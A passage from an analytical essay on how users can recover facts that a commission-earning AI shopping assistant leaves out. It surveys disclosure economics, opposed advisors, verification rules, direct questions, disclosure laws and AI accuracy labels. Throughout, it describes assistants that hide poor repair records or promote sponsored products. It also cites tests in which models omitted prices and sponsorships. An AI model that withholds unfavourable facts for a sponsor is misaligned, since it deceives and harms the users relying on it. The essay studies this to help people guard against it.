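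Neither experiment involved a sponsor, and the bare label that failed was about AI, not money. A "Sponsored" label tells users about a stake, so it could work better. But *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which a chatbot that promoted particular books, even with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, still influenced choices much more than placement alone did.

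Both the political and flag experiments also held the advisor's behaviour mostly fixed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the bot from knowing which notice a participant had seen. This is good experimental practice, but it meant the bot could not exaggerate strategically in response to the notice. An operator that has to publish its instructions could look for ones that sound harmless and sell just as much. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a discreet label. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of the ads people prefer in chatbot answers, notes that an ad inside an answer may read smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that a company can misreport its aims, and argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

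### A discount with nothing to attach to

In most of these experiments, the advisor's influence was visible. An estimator who distrusted a suggestion of $24 could write down a lower number. People who read the political bot's instructions could argue against what it said, and Smith and colleagues' interface could highlight the phrase that was influencing the reader. When an assistant misleads by leaving something out, there is no number to lower or phrase to highlight.

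Suppose a user knows about the commission and correctly concludes that the assistant is hiding one bad fact about a washing machine. Based on what the assistant has told her, the machine would be worth $500 to her. A poor repair record would lower that by $200, noise by $120, high water use by $60 and a short warranty by $20. If all four are equally likely, she should subtract the average, $100, and value the machine at $400.

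If the price is $420, she won't buy. That is the right decision if the hidden fact is the repair record or the noise. But if it is the water use or the warranty, the machine would be worth $440 or $480 to her, and she should have bought it. She therefore makes a mistake in half the cases, even though her belief is fully Bayesian. A notice giving the exact commission might make her more certain that the assistant was hiding something, but she still wouldn't know which fact it was.

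She may also distrust the wrong facts. She can see the price, energy rating and spin speed, and all three are accurate. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the flags rated the bot as less reliable and its advice as more biased, which was justified because the bot was manipulating them. A shopping assistant that only omits facts would deserve narrower distrust. If the commission makes her doubt the energy rating, she has discounted something true and still hasn't thought about the repair record.

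Even seeing the assistant's full instructions might not help a user. An operator can tell its assistant to favour brand A without mentioning, or even knowing, that the brand's pumps tend to fail. A user who reads that instruction learns to be wary of brand A, but she doesn't learn about the pump failures.

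## What else helps people recover what was left out?

A user who knows about the commission still has to adjust for it herself, and she can't adjust for a missing fact she never thinks of. Some remedies show her the fact instead. She can consult a second assistant with a different stake, ask questions and check claims, or rely on a law that requires sellers to disclose it.

### Advisors with opposed stakes

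In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts when information is verifiable. A sophisticated receiver who knows the parties' interests and which facts matter may not need competition, because unravelling can work with a single sender. For an unsophisticated or poorly informed receiver, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

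A second assistant with an opposing interest can reveal what the first withholds, even to a user who believes whatever verifiable facts she sees and infers nothing from silence. Suppose one assistant earns a commission if she buys a certain washing machine, and another earns one if she buys a rival brand. If she overrates the machine, the second assistant gains by showing her the fact that corrects her, and if she underrates it, the first assistant does. As long as both have all the evidence, her belief can settle only on the truth. She doesn't need to know about either commission, so this works for Anna as well as Ben.

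The argument holds only if, for every fact, some advisor gains by revealing it. Two shops that compete over brands both lose if the user keeps her old machine, so neither has a reason to mention that a $40 pump would fix it.

The cutoff model from earlier sections shows how much the advisors' stakes and sources each matter. The repair record is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each assistant has it with probability 0.75. The table gives the average squared error of Ben, who guesses 0.50 after silence, and of a user who corrects fully.

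| Assistants the user consults | Ben's error | Careful user's error |
|---|---|---|
| One, which gains from a high guess | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Two with the same sponsor and the same sources | 0.052 | 0.037 |
| Two with the same sponsor and independent sources | 0.044 | 0.013 |
| Two with opposed stakes | 0.021 | 0.021 |

When two assistants have opposing stakes, one shows good records and the other shows bad ones. If both are silent, the assistant that would have gained from showing the record doesn't have it. This is equally likely whether the record is good or bad, so Ben's face-value guess of 0.50 is correct, and he does as well as anyone.

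A second assistant with the same sponsor hardly helps Ben, because neither will show him a bad record. It helps the careful user a great deal if the two have independent sources, because for 94% of machines, at least one of them will have the record. If both are silent, she should lower her guess from 1/3 to 1/5.

She loses this benefit if the assistants lack the same information. If two assistants search the same pages, either both have the record or neither does, so she learns nothing new when the second is also silent. If she mistakes them for independent sources, she will guess 1/5 when she should guess 1/3. This mistake is easy to make because chatbots with different names can run on the same underlying model.

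Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that adding advisors can leave the person they advise worse off when showing evidence is costly. An advisor who expects others to inform that person has less to gain from showing evidence himself.

### Does competition make people less careful?

In the laboratory, competition has brought out more facts but has also made buyers more trusting. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) describes an early version of an experiment that compared a single seller with competing sellers. Buyers did not know how much evidence a seller had. In the monopoly treatment, a buyer read one seller's message and stated how much she would pay. In the competitive treatment, she read messages from four sellers and picked one before stating how much she would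 pay.

*Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) reports that sellers disclosed more when they had competitors, but buyers became more naive, which offset the benefit of the extra disclosure. Describing a situation as competitive was enough to change how buyers behaved. The researchers compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people who feel protected take more risks, and warn that firms could exploit it. For example, a shopping assistant that claims to have "compared 50 sellers" might make users less wary whether or not those sellers' interests conflict.

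Sheth (2021), however, found in *Disclosure of information under competition* that competition increased both disclosure and receivers' welfare. Sheth's receivers strongly preferred disclosed to undisclosed information, which may explain the different result. A receiver who can choose a sender that discloses doesn't have to work out what another sender's silence means. A user in a similar position could skip any washing machine whose repair record she can't see, if a comparable machine comes with one.

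Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, conclude that naivety may be less common among buyers where real-world features prompt them to look closely.

### Which claim should a user check?

A user with only one advisor can still check some of what it tells her, but she may be willing to take the time to look up only one thing. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a speaker who always wants the listener to say yes. Whether the listener should say yes depends on two facts, and she can check only one. For example, an employer might have time to interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers.

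Suppose a washing machine has a score between 0 and 1 for reliability and another for running costs, with every combination equally likely. It is worth buying if the two scores add up to at least 1. A user who ignores the assistant and looks up the reliability score should buy if it is at least 1/2, and will be wrong about one machine in four. She does better by letting the assistant choose which score to show her and buying only if that score is at least 2/3. She is then wrong about one machine in six. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better, including rules that let her hear the assistant's claims and then choose which score to check.

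The high threshold corrects for the assistant's choice to show the better score. If that score is 2/3, the other averages 1/3, so the total averages 1. The wary buyer in the model of Hoffmann and colleagues reasons the same way. A user who took the score at face value would accept any score of at least 1/2. She would buy 75% of machines instead of 56% and be wrong about 25% of all machines, so she would do no better than if she had ignored the assistant.

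No rule based on one check can eliminate mistakes. Suppose one machine is good in two respects, a second is good only in the first, and a third is good only in the second. Whatever the assistant says to get the good machine accepted, it can also say about the other two, and a single check can expose only one of the bad machines. The user must therefore sometimes reject the good machine or sometimes accept a bad one.

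Unpredictable checks sometimes work better than a fixed rule. Suppose three facts matter, each is equally likely to be good or bad, and a machine is worth buying if at least two are good. The best fixed rule misjudges 25% of machines. The user can reduce this to about 19% by asking the assistant to name two good facts and checking one of them, chosen by coin toss. Machines with at least two good facts always pass, and those with only one pass half the time. This works only if the assistant has to name both facts before the user reveals which one she will check.

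### Does it matter who chooses the check?

Burdea and her co-authors studied this question in a laboratory experiment in which a sender saw two numbers from 1 to 9 and made claims about both to a receiver. The receiver earned most by accepting if the numbers added up to at least 11 (or 9, in another version) and rejecting otherwise. The sender gained whenever the receiver accepted. Some receivers saw only the claims. Others also saw one of the actual numbers, chosen either by the sender or by the receiver after reading the claims.

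Receivers earned significantly more when they saw a real number, but whether the sender or the receiver chose it made no significant difference. Senders who had the choice almost always showed the higher number. Receivers who had the choice looked up the lower claim about a third of the time.

When the sender chose which number to show, receivers looked mainly at whether it was high enough, but receivers who chose the number themselves looked mainly at whether it matched the sender's claim. A match can be misleading, because a sender with an 8 and a 2 can report the 8 honestly, inflate the 2, and pass if the receiver looks up the 8.

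Burdea and colleagues also calculated which strategies would have worked well against these senders. A receiver who chooses which number to see should check the one with the higher claim, and accept only if the claims add up to enough and the number is high and matches its claim. When the sender chooses which number to show, the receiver should accept only if the claims add up to enough and the number is high.

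A shopper can therefore do about as well by following the link an assistant offers as by choosing which claim to check herself, as long as she asks for strong evidence. But receivers in the experiment knew that exactly two numbers mattered and saw a claim about each. In the washing machine case, the assistant makes no claim about the repair record, so the shopper has no claim about it to check.

### Asking about the missing fact

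A direct question makes an omission visible. If the user asks how often the machine breaks down, the assistant has to give her the record, say it doesn't have it, or evade the question. If it doesn't answer, she can see that information is missing, as with the blank in the number game.

When an advisor says "I don't have that information", it may be true, but the user usually can't check, so she should treat the reply like any other silence. Even if she lowers her guess too little, she does better than a user who never thought about the record.

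The question also makes a bad record harder to hide, because the assistant would have to refuse to answer or say something false, rather than just talk about something else. In Wu and colleagues' flight-booking tests, models left out prices and sponsorships, but the researchers found no false statements about the flights. This is some reason to expect a true answer to a direct question. A language model can still get a figure wrong by accident, so it helps to ask for a link as well.

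How much a user recovers depends on which questions she asks. In the previous section, a user knew that the assistant was hiding one of four equally likely flaws in a $420 machine, but not which one, and she made the wrong decision half the time. If she asks about the repair record and gets a true answer, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she then asks about noise, she always decides correctly. Asking only about noise doesn't help, because she turns the machine down whatever the answer is.

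She can ask these questions only if she has already thought of the four possible flaws. She could ask about drawbacks in general, but a self-interested assistant can reply that the warranty is short and mention nothing else. As Dziuda's model implies, admitting a small drawback is weak evidence of honesty. "Do you know of any fault that would cost me more than $80?" is harder to answer with a minor admission, and it covers faults she hasn't thought of. She can't easily verify a "no", but it is a definite claim that someone could later show to be false.

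She could also ask a different assistant for a list of questions to answer before buying any washing machine. That assistant doesn't need this model's repair record to tell her that repair records matter. If both assistants overlook the same issue, however, the list may lack the question she most needs.

### Laws that name the fact

A law can require sellers to disclose a fact so that buyers don't have to think of it themselves. Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones did not. After the law, the fattest dressings lost market share.

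If shoppers had assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings, labeling the dressing with the most fat could not have lowered their opinion of it. The lost sales suggest that many had underestimated its fat content. They may not have noticed the missing label, or may have noticed it but not been suspicious enough.

Disclosure laws can also change the product itself. Jin and Leslie (2003) studied Los Angeles County, which introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. Inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. The health improvement could not be fully explained by customers moving to cleaner restaurants, so restaurants seem to have become cleaner, which could benefit even diners who never looked at the cards.

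Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review research on disclosure in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* and find that well-designed disclosure rules generally improve quality and help people choose. They also note that public report cards in healthcare led some providers to select their patients by risk. A firm that has to publish a measure may find ways to improve the number without improving the service.

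Compulsory disclosure can also cost consumers money. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) models firms that compete for customers, some of whom infer too little from a firm's silence about quality. Competition and careful customers don't necessarily protect the naive ones, and educating consumers can encourage firms to exploit those who remain naive. In the model, a disclosure law makes the market efficient again but shifts some of the gains from consumers to firms.

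### Labels for AI systems

Erlei and his co-authors tested disclosure rules in a simulated market for AI systems. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, made ten decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about loan applications and ten about whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which economists call lemons, 15% of the time.

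The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Participants knew that this number stayed the same but not what it was. The pool was refreshed after every decision so that they couldn't stick with a system that had worked. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each system, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. One further group, which faced nine lemons, also saw a data-quality score that let them identify the good system with certainty.

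The table shows how often people who delegated chose a lemon. The last column shows how often they would have chosen one by picking at random among the systems with high accuracy scores.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Names only | Accuracy scores | Random choice among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

People used the accuracy scores well. With three lemons, they did even better than the last column, perhaps because something in the display gave them another clue. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less effectively as lemons became more common, and that they chose lemons 55 points too often in the worst pool, which had nine. That seems too harsh, because three of the four high-scoring systems in that pool are lemons, so even someone who reads the scores perfectly will choose a lemon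 75% of the time. By that standard, participants chose lemons only about 10 points too often.

With three lemons, the scores raised earnings by the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions. The gain was 0.8 with six lemons and 0.3 with nine, though the gain with nine could be due to chance.

Deciding whether to delegate at all was harder. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six lemons, a system picked at random is right 45% of the time, and one with a high score is right 65%. Seeing the scores should therefore have led many people to delegate, but it had no detectable effect on how often they did. With nine lemons, people delegated about a third of their decisions, although even a system with a high score would be right only about 34% of the time.

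Even with complete information, people who could identify the good system delegated only 58% of their decisions, although it was right 90% of the time. They still got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names. Erlei and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been overconfident, distrusted AI or preferred to stay in control.

The experiment made disclosure easier than in a real market. The scores were accurate and free, and no seller could choose a flattering test or leave a score out. Participants mostly had to avoid bad scores they could see, which is much easier than working out what a missing score means.

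An accuracy score also wouldn't reveal what the washing machine assistant leaves out. Everything it says about price, energy rating and spin speed is true, so it could score 100% while hiding every poor repair record. A useful label would have to cover omissions, for example by showing how often the repair record is poor when the assistant doesn't mention it.
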